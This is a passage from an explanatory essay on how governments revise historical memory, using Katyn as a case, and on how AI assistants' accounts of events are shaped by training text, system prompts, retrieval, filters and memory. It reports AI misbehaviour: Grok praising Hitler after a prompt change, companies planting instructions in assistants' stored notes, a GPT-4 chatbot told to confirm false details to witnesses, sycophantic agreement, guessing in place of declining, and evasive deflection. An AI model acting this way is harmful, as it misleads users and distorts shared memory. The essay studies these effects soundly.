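Wang's own research in China offers better evidence that people pass on memories by talking at home. In a 2008 survey of 4,000 adults, people who had grown up in areas with more government-led killings during the Cultural Revolution trusted national leaders less. The same was true of those too young to have seen the violence if their parents discussed politics at home. But the memory also made people more cautious and less willing to protest. Wang calls them "silent dissidents", and cites research on Ukraine by Arturas Rozenas and Yuri Zhukov in which victims of past repression joined mass opposition when the regime could no longer control society by force. A government may therefore not discover how badly its revision has failed until it has lost the power to respond.

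### Katyn and the record abroad

In 1940 the Soviet authorities murdered about 22,000 Polish officers and other prisoners in the Katyn forest and elsewhere, according to The Moscow Times (2012). The Red Army had captured them after invading eastern Poland in September 1939 (Fischer, *Stalin's Killing Field*). When the Polish leader in exile, Władysław Sikorski, visited Moscow in December 1941, Stalin told him that the Soviet Union had released all its Polish prisoners. In April 1943 the Germans, who by then occupied the area, announced that they had found mass graves. Moscow blamed the Germans for the killings for the next 47 years.

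Poles had strong reasons to doubt the Soviet version. History News Network describes hundreds of thousands of people who had lost a relative, friend or colleague. If they rejected that version, they could expect hints that they sympathised with the Nazis, and most kept quiet for decades. Their silence was closer to preference falsification than to forgetting. Yet they couldn't find out how the men had died or, in most cases, where the bodies were.

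People abroad could say more. In 1951 the US Congress set up a special committee on the Katyn massacre, which questioned witnesses, including some who had been at the 1943 exhumations. Its report of December 1952 unequivocally blamed the Soviet Union. But Polejowski notes in *The Katyn Deception* that neither the report nor the careful research of Polish émigrés had any chance of official acceptance in the Soviet bloc.

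Western governments were sometimes reluctant to preserve the record of Katyn. American documents released in 2012 support the suspicion that high officials in Washington suppressed testimony about it during the war, apparently because President Roosevelt did not want to anger an ally. In Britain, a local council withdrew permission for a memorial after pressure from the Foreign Office, according to the Hoover Institution. Campaigners still built one in a London cemetery in 1976. The Defence Ministry forbade former servicemen to wear uniform at the ceremony, but several did. Records kept abroad are beyond the reach of the police in the country revising its history, but they still depend on people who are willing to displease their own government.

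The Soviet Union admitted responsibility for the Katyn massacre on April 13, 1990. The U.S. congressional report had been public for 37 years, so the evidence abroad cannot have forced the admission on its own. Mikhail Gorbachev had since allowed franker discussion of Soviet history and was losing control of Poland, where continued denial was eroding goodwill toward him. Without the record abroad, he might have been able to offer the Poles much less.

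Even then, the official statement put the dead at about 15,000, more than 6,000 too low. The most damaging proof came from Moscow's own archives two years later, when Boris Yeltsin released documents including a letter to Stalin from Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police. Russian courts have since played the massacre down as a rogue operation. Another article from the Hoover Institution says that Soviet leaders from Stalin to Gorbachev, and later Putin, shared a strategy: deny for as long as possible, "and then admit as little as possible".

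### Six conditions

These cases, together with the schoolbooks and the Capitol riot, suggest six conditions that affect whether official revision succeeds.

| Condition | Revision is more likely to fail when | Most relevant cases | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of channels | People come across a competing account in the course of ordinary life | East German viewers in 1989 | Strong for what people learn, weaker for what they conclude |
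| Demand for the truth | People have a reason to look | Beijing students, Instagram users | Strong |
| Fit with earlier beliefs | The official account contradicts what people around them already think | German districts under the Nazis, Republicans after January 6, Poles | Strong |
| Access to the young | The government can't control what children learn | Chinese politics textbooks, Nazi schooling | Moderate |
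| Living witnesses | Witnesses can speak without danger or shame | Crimean Tatars and Russian families | Moderate |
| Time | The government weakens while somebody still remembers | Katyn | Weak |

The evidence on channels and demand is strong partly because researchers could observe each changing while much else stayed the same. It also shows that neither alone is enough to make official revision fail. The Beijing students had a channel but did not want to use it, and the families of the Katyn victims could not find out what had happened, however much they wanted to.

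People's earlier beliefs appear to matter in almost every case, and they can work for or against the reviser. They protected Poles from a false account, and they help explain why free access to the January 6 footage has changed so few minds. Revision is therefore easier when the new account flatters its audience.

The Chinese textbooks are good evidence that lessons change young people's attitudes, but much weaker evidence that lessons overwrite the memory of a particular event. The evidence that witnesses matter comes mainly from comparisons between groups that differ in several ways. Witnesses also do not always defend an accurate account, as the Confederate veterans showed.

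Time is the hardest condition to assess because it mostly acts through the others. Witnesses die, children grow up with the new textbooks, and fewer people have a reason to ask what happened. But time can also help the truth if the government changes before the memory is gone. The Soviet denial of Katyn lasted almost half a century and then collapsed within two years. A Russian family, however, could forget an arrested uncle within two generations.

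With six conditions that often change together, and only about ten cases, nobody can work out how much weight each deserves.

### The erasures nobody counts

All of these cases were also remembered well enough for somebody to study them, which makes revision look weaker than it is. Suppose that governments try to erase 100 massacres, and in 60 cases succeed so completely that no historian ever hears of the event. The truth eventually comes out in 30 of the other 40. A researcher who studies the 40 known cases will conclude that three-quarters of attempts fail, when the real figure is 30 percent.

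Katyn was nearly one of the missing cases. The Germans found the graves because their army happened to occupy that forest. Those graves held about 4,400 bodies, a fifth of the dead. The other prisoners had vanished from camps and prisons, and their families did not know where they were buried until the Soviet Union began to open up. If the front had stopped further west, Poles would still have known that the men were missing, but the world might never have had a place to connect with the crime.

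Forgetting inside families is similarly hard to measure. In Slade's groups, 44 percent of participants mentioned a relative who had suffered repression, but people with such a relative were probably more willing to join a discussion of the subject. In a national survey that Slade cites, only 13.7 percent of Russians reported one. About 24 million people went through the Soviet camps and special settlements between 1929 and 1953. Not all were Russian, but they have enough descendants, nieces and nephews that the true share of Russians with a repressed relative is very likely above one in seven. Some of those who didn't report one may be hiding what they know, and others may sincerely believe that nothing happened to their family.

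The bias also runs the other way to some extent, because historians rarely study clumsy attempts that people see through within a week. Researchers could reduce the bias by choosing events from court files or burial records before they know whether anyone remembers them, and then interviewing people who live nearby. This would find events that people have forgotten but that are still in the archives, though it would miss any whose files the government had destroyed.

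## Where does an assistant's account of an event come from, and who can change it?

When a ministry rewrites a schoolbook, anyone who kept the old edition can compare the two, but an AI assistant writes each answer anew, so there is no old edition to compare. Several parties can change the assistant's account of an event, and which of them matters most depends on how recent the event is.

Suppose someone in Almery asks an assistant why so many people drowned when the ferry sank in 2009, and who was to blame when a crane collapsed in the harbour last week. The assistant's language model finished training some months ago, so it can answer the question about the ferry from what it learned then. The crane collapsed after the training ended, so the assistant has to look that up.

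### From training text to finished answer

A model is a large set of numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the developer feeds it an enormous amount of text, mostly web pages, and a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting how each text continues. If 800 of 1,000 pages about the ferry blame a storm and 200 mention the chained exits, the model will tend to give the storm as the cause, although the language and wording of the question also affect the answer. Everyone who wrote about the ferry has a little influence on the answer, as does the developer, who chose which pages to use. But a page published today doesn't affect the model until the developer trains it again, and users can't tell which pages shaped an answer.

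The developer then trains the model on examples of good answers and on ratings of the model's attempts. This post-training affects when the model refuses, how it handles disputes and what tone it takes. The developer could use it to make every answer about the ferry begin with the official inquiry. The change would take days or weeks, and outsiders could discover it only by comparing answers from before and after.

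Once the assistant is in use, the provider adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each user's question. Adding one sentence to it can change the answers about the ferry and the crane for every user within minutes. Most users never see these instructions, though a few companies publish theirs.

The answer about the crane depends mainly on retrieval. The assistant sends a query to a search engine, gets back passages from a few pages and writes its answer from them. Search companies, publishers and anyone who can put a page online can therefore influence the answer. If the harbour company's press release is free to read and the local paper's investigation is behind a paywall, the assistant may have only the company's version to summarise. Users can check this stage more easily than the others, because assistants usually link to the pages they used.

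Some providers also run a separate program that checks the answer and blocks it if it touches on a forbidden subject. They can forbid a new subject at any time. Users may notice that an answer has vanished or been replaced by a stock apology, but they won't see who made the rule.

Finally, many assistants store notes about each user and use them when answering. Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had kept on 80 people. ChatGPT had created 96 percent of the notes without the user explicitly asking. In a separate study of 38 people, assistants with memory tended to reflect users' political views back at them. An Almery sailor and a ministry official could therefore get different accounts of the ferry, but nobody has directly tested whether stored notes change how assistants present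 news.

| Stage | Who can alter the answer | How soon it takes effect | What a user can notice | Matters most for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Anyone who publishes a lot, and the developer | Months | Almost nothing | The ferry |
| Post-training | The developer | Days or weeks | Refusals, a change of tone | The ferry |
| System prompt | The provider | Minutes | Nothing, unless the provider publishes it | Both |
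| Retrieval | Publishers, search companies, the provider | Minutes to days | Links to sources | The crane |
| Output filter | The provider | Minutes | A missing or cut-off answer | Both |
| Personalisation | The provider, the user, sometimes outsiders | The next chat | Little, unless users compare answers | Both |

Users can also change an answer by how they ask. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 at first agreed that demands for democracy had driven the Arab Spring. When the researchers put a brief counterargument before the question, it answered that democracy had not been the main motive.

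In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) tested five small and medium-sized models on 500 contested events, each with a mainstream account and a documented revisionist one. They asked the models for texts such as museum labels, newspaper articles and policy briefs. With neutral requests, between 11 and 32 percent of the answers were not clearly closer to the mainstream account. Some of these answers were plain mistakes. One model, asked for a museum label about a 1957 Soviet industrial accident, described a burst dam, when in fact a nuclear waste tank had exploded. When the request called for the revisionist version, the figure rose to between 81 and 97 percent. Someone who asks for a false account presumably knows what they are getting, but people who later read it on a website may not.

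### State media in the training text

The best evidence on pretraining comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026). They asked whether a government can influence assistants it doesn't regulate, just by controlling the news they learn from. Companies rarely reveal their training text, so the researchers investigated this through six linked studies.

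Researchers first gathered writing they could trace to the Chinese state, which they call state-coordinated media. It consisted of 530,694 newspaper articles that followed a central government script and 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. They then searched for it in the 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, a public collection of web text that developers can use for training, counting a match when two documents shared many five-word sequences. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who left out state newspapers would still take in most of this text.

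*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' summary in Good Authority, reports that a typical training set contains 41 times as much state-produced news as Chinese-language Wikipedia. That figure includes copies of state text anywhere on the web, but only Wikipedia pages on Wikipedia's own site. When Waight and colleagues searched for copies of Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio was 12, which is still large.

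A public collection can't show what text OpenAI or Anthropic trained on, so the researchers tested commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave the models the first ten words of each and checked whether they produced the rest. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. Since models memorise only a small part of their training text, the tested models had probably seen much more of this material.

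To test whether such text changes answers, the researchers needed a model they could train themselves, so they used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese text. They trained it further on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled papers on similar topics, or ordinary Chinese web pages. A different model then judged whether the retrained version or the original gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government. If the added text had made no difference, it would have picked each about half the time. It picked the version trained on 6,400 scripted articles almost 80 percent of the time when the questions were in Chinese.

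All three sets had some effect, but scripted news had the largest. The original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered that China is an autocracy. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered, "China is a democratic country."

This effect would probably be smaller in a commercial model. Llama was trained on the scripted articles last, and text that comes late tends to have more influence. It also had little other Chinese text to balance them, whereas a commercial model learns from the same articles mixed in with far more material.

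The researchers could still look for signs of the effect in commercial models, because a question in Chinese draws more heavily on Chinese training text. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which answer came from which question, chose the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. On questions about other subjects, they chose it 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance. When a model judged the answers instead, the share was 69 percent for Claude Sonnet, 73 percent for GPT-3.5, 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus.

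The researchers had written those questions themselves, so they repeated the test with real people's questions mentioning Xi or the Communist Party. They took some from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and others from Chinese question-and-answer websites, and got the same result. Half of the political requests they sampled from the ChatGPT conversations asked for material for school essays or work tasks, so an assistant's slant can reach teachers and colleagues who never asked it anything.

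The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of their national language's speakers. The government of such a country can influence much of what people write in that language. In countries with little press freedom, the models tended to describe the authorities more favourably in the national language than in English. In countries with a free press, the difference was small or slightly reversed.

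The researchers ran these audits between late 2023 and early 2025, on models that the companies have since retired. In 2026 they repeated the analyses with newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Good Authority shows the same relationship with press freedom for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries. The slant has therefore persisted beyond at least one generation of models.

### Other reasons why answers differ between languages

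Patriotism can't be the whole explanation. People may write more warmly about their own country without any government telling them to, but if that were the only cause, the models would also be more favourable to Denmark in Danish. The free countries showed little such effect.

A more serious alternative is that models write more positively in Chinese about everything. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, asked four models to write letters, reports and other texts about 60 political issues in both languages. GPT-4o-mini's share of entirely positive texts on China-related issues rose from 6 percent in English to 22 percent in Chinese, but its share on US-related issues also rose, from 10 to 18.5 percent. On these figures, general positivity could account for about half of the change on China. That is probably an overestimate, because the US-related issues included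 topics such as China and Russia cooperating against the United States, on which a positive text hardly favours the US. Waight and colleagues also found almost no difference on their questions about other subjects.

Censorship could produce the same slant even without scripted articles, because when censors delete critical posts, the writing left for a model to learn from is more favourable. The experiment with Llama tested only the effect of adding state text, so we can't say how much of the slant in commercial models comes from propaganda and how much from missing criticism.

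These studies measured how favourably a model describes a government, not what it tells people about an event. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to collective memory by asking eleven models in twelve languages about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. Russians commemorate Alexander Popov as the inventor of radio, while most of the world credits Guglielmo Marconi. The models named Marconi in almost every answer, whatever the language, but named Popov in 85 percent of answers in Russian and about half of those in other languages. Only 4.6 percent of all answers presented one inventor as a settled fact without mentioning a rival. Language therefore mainly affected whether an answer named the lesser-known candidate, not whether it mentioned a dispute.

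In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked recent versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini to rate, in 112 languages, 20 statements about the ongoing war in Ukraine. The score was the models' average agreement with ten pro-Russian statements minus their average agreement with ten pro-Ukrainian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. The answers leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but the score was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Public opinion of Russia also tended to be better in countries whose languages produced higher scores.

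Chupilkin suggested that wartime propaganda had entered the training text but did not trace any. A model's weak language skills could explain part of the pattern. There is little Sango text online, and a model that barely understands a statement may give both sides middling ratings, which moves the score towards zero just as sympathy for Russia would. *Friend or Foe?* (2026), a study of open models and Russian disinformation, found that the language of a question did not always shift answers in the direction that the politics of a model's main training language would suggest.

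### Whose news is left to read

The mix of news that models can learn from is changing as publishers block the programs that collect web pages for training. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched a large public training collection for outlets that governments own, fund or heavily influence, from the BBC to Russia's RT. Outlets under government editorial control accounted for 39 percent of the English pages from this group in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025.

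Most of this change came from independent public broadcasters leaving, rather than from growth in state propaganda. All these outlets together made up only 0.36 percent of English pages in 2013 and 0.19 percent in 2025. Multiplying the shares shows that controlled outlets rose from about 0.14 to 0.18 percent of all pages, while independent public broadcasters fell from about 0.22 to 0.01 percent.

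The label "controlled" also covers the US-funded Voice of America and Radio Free Asia. Li and colleagues applied a 2025 classification to every year, and it puts both outlets in the same group as Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. With the 2022 classification, the controlled share still rises from 33 to 82 percent. State-owned and publicly funded outlets matter most in languages with little other text. They supply 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages in the collection, and more than half of those pages come from controlled outlets.

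The same researchers tested how assistants answer when they consult such outlets. They gave four older models passages from state media and asked which country various disputed territories belong to. Answers in different languages differed most when the models read only one claimant's English-language articles, which governments aim at foreigners. Passages from all the claimants made the answers more consistent.

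State media also reduced the models' agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 comparisons and raised it in two. Li and colleagues treat this as a loss of accuracy, though Wikipedia can be wrong about which country an island belongs to. The finding about one-sided sources is more relevant to the Almery crane, because in the first days after an accident, the only pages to retrieve may come from organizations that already had a press office.

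### Rules on what a model may answer

The Chinese government also regulates models directly. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu, describes rules from August 2023 that require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image or undermines its unity. Providers must pass a security assessment and register before offering a service to the public, and 611 services had done so by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. After an enforcement campaign in 2025, the regulator reported that one company had stopped using questionable data sources and that others had improved their blocking of sensitive content.

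Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, and the five foreign ones less than 3 percent. Some Chinese models also gave more answers that were completely wrong. These made up about 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the foreign models. One Chinese model described the dissident Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. This looks more like a guess than a sign of censorship, which is how Pan and Xu count such answers. Censors had removed so much about Liu from the Chinese web that the model may have had little information about him to draw on.

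The government's rules probably explain much of the difference in refusals. The difference was smaller on less sensitive topics, and the only Chinese model released before the rules took effect refused least. But that is just one model, and Pan and Xu caution that they can't prove cause and effect. They also found that a model's country of origin affected refusals more than the language of the question did, while Lim and Röttger found that language affected tone slightly more than origin did. Both findings would make sense if developers deliberately train models to refuse, and if much of a model's tone comes from the text it is trained on.

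Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave models the same political requests set in China, a foreign country or an invented place. Chinese models refused much more often when the request concerned China. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Censors on Chinese social media make the same distinction, though the models also refused some criticism unrelated to organising. An account of June 4 falls under both restrictions because it involves China and a mass protest.

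In Chinese, the models deflected questions more often than they refused them. Deflection is harder to notice, since a user who reads a smooth paragraph about social stability may not realise that anything is missing.

Who a restriction affects also depends on where it is applied. A filter on a Chinese company's website affects only people who use that website, but a restriction in a model's weights affects anyone who uses the model, and many Chinese models are free to download. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that DeepSeek's R1 gave censored answers in several languages, and that models trained on its output did the same. A school abroad that builds a history tutor on such a model could adopt Chinese restrictions without knowing it.

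American models sometimes apply foreign restrictions with no government ordering them to. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, tested ten commercial models with English requests sent from Australia. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that they refused to write political criticism 34 percent of the time for countries that restrict such speech, and 14 percent for freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote every requested flyer criticising Donald Trump and none criticising Xi Jinping, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing. The board could not determine why, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026). The board asked for pamphlets and limericks, so the results don't show whether the same models would give an incomplete history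 of 1989.

### Grok and the American government

The clearest example of a company changing an assistant's answers overnight comes from Elon Musk's xAI. In May 2025 its assistant, Grok, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Waight and colleagues note that xAI acknowledged a software change had steered Grok towards the topic. The company said an employee had altered the system prompt without authorisation. Around the same time, Grok also expressed doubt that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews, which xAI blamed on the same change. xAI then began publishing Grok's system prompts.

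In July 2025, Grok started promoting antisemitism and praising Hitler after xAI told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims (Pelevina and Mervaala, 2026, *Whose story wins?*). The company soon removed the instruction.

In both cases a few lines of text changed Grok's answers about the past, and users noticed quickly because the results were crude. An instruction that affected only questions about the Almery ferry, and just moved the mention of the chains to the fourth paragraph, might go unnoticed for years.

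The US government has tried to influence models through its purchases. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order called for historical accuracy and criticized a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. This was a real failure that had led Google to suspend Gemini's generation of pictures of people in 2024.

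The order applies only to what the government buys, and it contains no list of approved facts. But a company would rather not maintain a separate model for the government, and the officials who judge whether a model is neutral belong to the administration that calls the Capitol rioters peaceful patriots. Nobody seems to have tested whether any assistant has changed its account of January 6 in response to the order.

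### Planting text for models to find

Waight and colleagues found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence the models they studied, though they expect governments to try. But McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, says foreign propaganda outlets already imitate legitimate media, often mainly to get false claims into AI models (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*).

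It is disputed how much such campaigns influence chatbots' answers. In a 2025 test by NewsGuard, ten chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites about a third of the time. Alyukov and colleagues, whose study Pelevina and Mervaala discuss, found little evidence that such campaigns work. In their test, chatbots repeated false claims in only about 5 percent of answers. They argue that assistants fall back on propaganda when there is an "information void", meaning that no better source covers the subject.

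The two groups asked different kinds of questions. NewsGuard chose claims that it knew the network was spreading, many of which reputable outlets had never mentioned, so its figure is a poor guide to everyday use. But the void explanation is only partly reassuring. So much has been written about the war in Ukraine that a few more false pages will be lost among the rest. Far fewer people have written about a crane in Almery or a massacre in a region with no independent press, so a campaign needs less text to dominate there, and few outsiders know enough to spot it.

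Microsoft's security researchers found that 31 companies had tried to plant instructions, such as to treat the company as a trusted source, in the notes that assistants store about users. The companies were trying to sell things, but a political group could try the same method.

### Mistakes nobody intended

Assistants also get events wrong when nobody is trying to influence them. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers to questions about the news, given by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious ones in 31 percent of answers, and 20 percent had major accuracy problems. An earlier BBC test had found significant problems in 51 percent of answers,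 but it covered fewer questions and only the BBC's own journalists judged the answers, so the difference doesn't prove that assistants had improved.

ChatGPT once named Francis as the current pope after he had died. Its training text was full of pages that called Francis the pope, and the assistant had presumably either not searched or not used what it found. The same kind of error could occur with the question about the ferry if a court has reopened the case since the training ended, but not with the question about the crane, because the model has no old answer to repeat.

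Those tests are more than a year old and models have improved a great deal since, but some of the best still often guess when they lack a fact. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In November 2026 the rate was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In late October it was 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

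These rates cover only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59 percent of the other 30, it gives about 18 wrong answers and declines to answer about 12 questions. At a rate of 4 percent, it would give about one wrong answer. The low rates suggest that guessing depends partly on how developers train a model.

An assistant is most likely to guess when the record is thin, as it is for most local disasters. If it invents a cause for the crane's collapse, the next person to ask may well get a different one, and people in Almery would end up believing different stories, much as they would after deliberate flooding. An outdated answer about the ferry is more likely to be the same for everyone, and so more likely to become the version people hold in common.

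## Do people adopt the account an assistant gives them?

An assistant's account of the Almery sinking can become the common version only if readers believe it, remember it months later and tell others. Since 2024 researchers have run many experiments on whether people believe what a chatbot tells them, but fewer on whether the belief lasts and hardly any on whether people repeat it. Photographs and written questions can also change what people remember, so researchers need to compare a chatbot's effect with theirs.

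### False memories before chatbots

People reconstruct an event when they remember it, so something they learn afterward can become part of the memory. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect and have studied it for about half a century. In a typical experiment, people watch a film of an accident, read a text with a false detail, and later report having seen that detail. *The misinformation effect* (2026), a replication of a well-known 1978 experiment, found that the effect was robust but arose partly because participants gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

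In 2007 Dario Sacchi, Franca Agnoli and Elizabeth Loftus tested Italians' memory of two protests by showing them either genuine or doctored photographs. One doctored picture added large crowds beside the man who blocked the tanks in Beijing in 1989. The other added riot police and a masked protester to a peaceful march against the Iraq war in Rome in 2003. People who saw the doctored pictures remembered a bigger crowd in Beijing and a more violent march in Rome. They were also less inclined to join a protest in future.

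Some of them may have had no clear memory of the march and inferred the violence from the picture. This makes little difference to collective memory, since most people's knowledge of most public events also comes from secondhand sources.

In a 2013 study, Steven Frenda and colleagues showed more than 5,000 readers of the online magazine *Slate* three real political events and one fabricated one, each with a photograph. About half said they remembered the fabricated event, and more than a quarter said they had seen it on the news. Conservatives were more likely to remember a fabricated event in which Barack Obama shook hands with the president of Iran, and liberals one in which George W. Bush was on holiday with a baseball star during Hurricane Katrina. *Memories for Public Events in the Internet Age* (2025), a review of research on false news stories, also concludes that these stories can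 distort memory of public events, perhaps more so when they suit a person's politics.

AI makes doctored pictures easier to produce and can also turn them into videos. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn and Archiwaranguprok, 2024), participants looked at original photographs and later saw either the same ones or altered versions. AI-generated videos made from AI-edited photographs produced the most false recollections, about twice as many as the unedited photographs, according to the MIT Media Lab.

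### A chatbot that questions witnesses

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on whether a conversation with AI can do the same. The researchers showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery and divided them into four groups of 50. One group went straight to a memory test. Another first answered 25 written yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One of these asked about a camera near where the robbers had left their car, although they had come on foot. A third group got the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script.

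The last group got them from a GPT-4 chatbot, which also commented on each answer. The researchers had instructed it to confirm the false details. When one participant doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have". The participant later reported seeing the tattoo.

| How the group was questioned | False details accepted the same day | One week later |
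|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10.8 percent | 20.4 percent |
| In writing | 21.6 percent | 29.2 percent |
| By a scripted chatbot | 26.8 percent | 28.4 percent |
| By the GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4 percent | 36.8 percent |

On the first day, people who had talked to the GPT-4 chatbot accepted more than three times as many false details as people who had not been questioned, and were about twice as confident in them. A week later they accepted only 1.8 times as many, because the unquestioned group now accepted almost twice as many as before. Chan and colleagues suggest that, over time, people forget where they got a detail. The memory test may have contributed to the increase, since it asked everyone whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo.

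Misleading questions asked on paper had about two-fifths of the GPT-4 chatbot's same-day effect on false memories. Much of the rest of the chatbot's effect may have come from its telling people their answers were right, since earlier experiments had found that an interviewer's confirmation strengthens false memories. Chan and colleagues did not include a human interviewer who behaved the same way, so we can't tell whether being questioned by a machine made any difference.

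Later experiments support the main result, but some details differ. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read a news-style article. Some then read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot, and for half of them the AI mixed in false claims. The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories. The misleading summary produced slightly more than an honest one, but with 36 people in each group the difference could have been due to chance, according to *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026). People who had talked to the misleading chatbot were the least confident in their memories, whereas the chatbot in the robbery experiment had made people more confident in the false details. The robbery chatbot praised people for their answers, which may explain the difference.

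Even unintended errors in an AI-written account can distort people's memory of an event. *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-written police report on it. When the report contained errors, people remembered the incident less accurately. Asking them to look out for errors, or showing them footage from the officer's body camera, largely prevented this.

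A chatbot can also help people remember. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, found that people recalled an event better in a later interview if a chatbot had taken a first account from them. The harm in the other experiments came from what the chatbots added. Ordinary assistants aren't instructed to confirm false details, but they tend to agree with their users, so someone who asks about the robbers' car may get an answer that assumes there was one, even if there wasn't.

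### What readers take from a summary

Most people who ask an assistant about a past event did not witness it and want a short explanation. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested how such summaries affect opinion. They chose two events that few Americans know well, the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests for courses on the history of ethnic minorities.

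Each of 1,912 Americans read about both events in one of four versions. One came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o wrote the other three. The researchers specified no political view for one of these, and gave the model liberal opinions to adopt for another and conservative opinions for the third. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are acceptable, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

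People who had read Wikipedia averaged 3.47, and those who had read the default AI summaries averaged 3.57. Researchers usually report such differences as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

The standard deviation was about 0.7, so the effect size d was 0.1 / 0.7, or 0.14. If you picked one person at random from each group, the reader of the AI summary would be more liberal about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the summaries had made no difference. Liberal framing moved opinion twice as far, by 0.28. Conservative framing moved it by 0.13 in the other direction, mainly among people who were already conservative.

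Shu's participants read only two short texts, yet the small effect (d = 0.14) was about the same size as the effects of China's new politics textbooks after up to three years of use. The comparison favours the AI summaries, however, because Shu and colleagues asked their questions straight after the reading, while many of the Chinese students answered years after they had first used the textbooks.

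The result for the default summaries is the most relevant to ordinary use, because nobody had asked for a slant. An unrequested slant in the emphasis or wording of a factually correct text is called latent framing bias. This result is also the weakest of the three positive results. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no clear effect of the default summaries in any group. The comparison with Wikipedia also can't show which text was slanted, since the same difference would appear if GPT-4o were neutral and Wikipedia leaned slightly to the right.

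*Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, also tested what readers learn. Readers of AI summaries answered more factual questions correctly than readers of Wikipedia (d = 0.48). In a smaller experiment with 193 people, AI summaries had the same advantage over a blog post by experts. Knowing that AI had written the text made no difference. The AI summaries had shorter sentences and were easier to read, which may be why people remembered more. However, the researchers tested people immediately after reading, and on only a few facts about each event.

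Readers of the slanted AI summaries also learned more facts than readers of Wikipedia. An assistant could therefore leave someone better informed about the Seattle strike and with a changed view of strikes. A quiz on the facts would not detect this reinterpretation, and an assistant could cause it without saying anything false.

None of these participants had to give up an earlier opinion of the events. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Karell said that the study would probably have found no effect if it had used the attacks of September 11, 2001 or the Capitol riot, because many people have strong views on them. That is a guess, but experiments with conversations offer some evidence about it.

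### Arguing with people who already have a view

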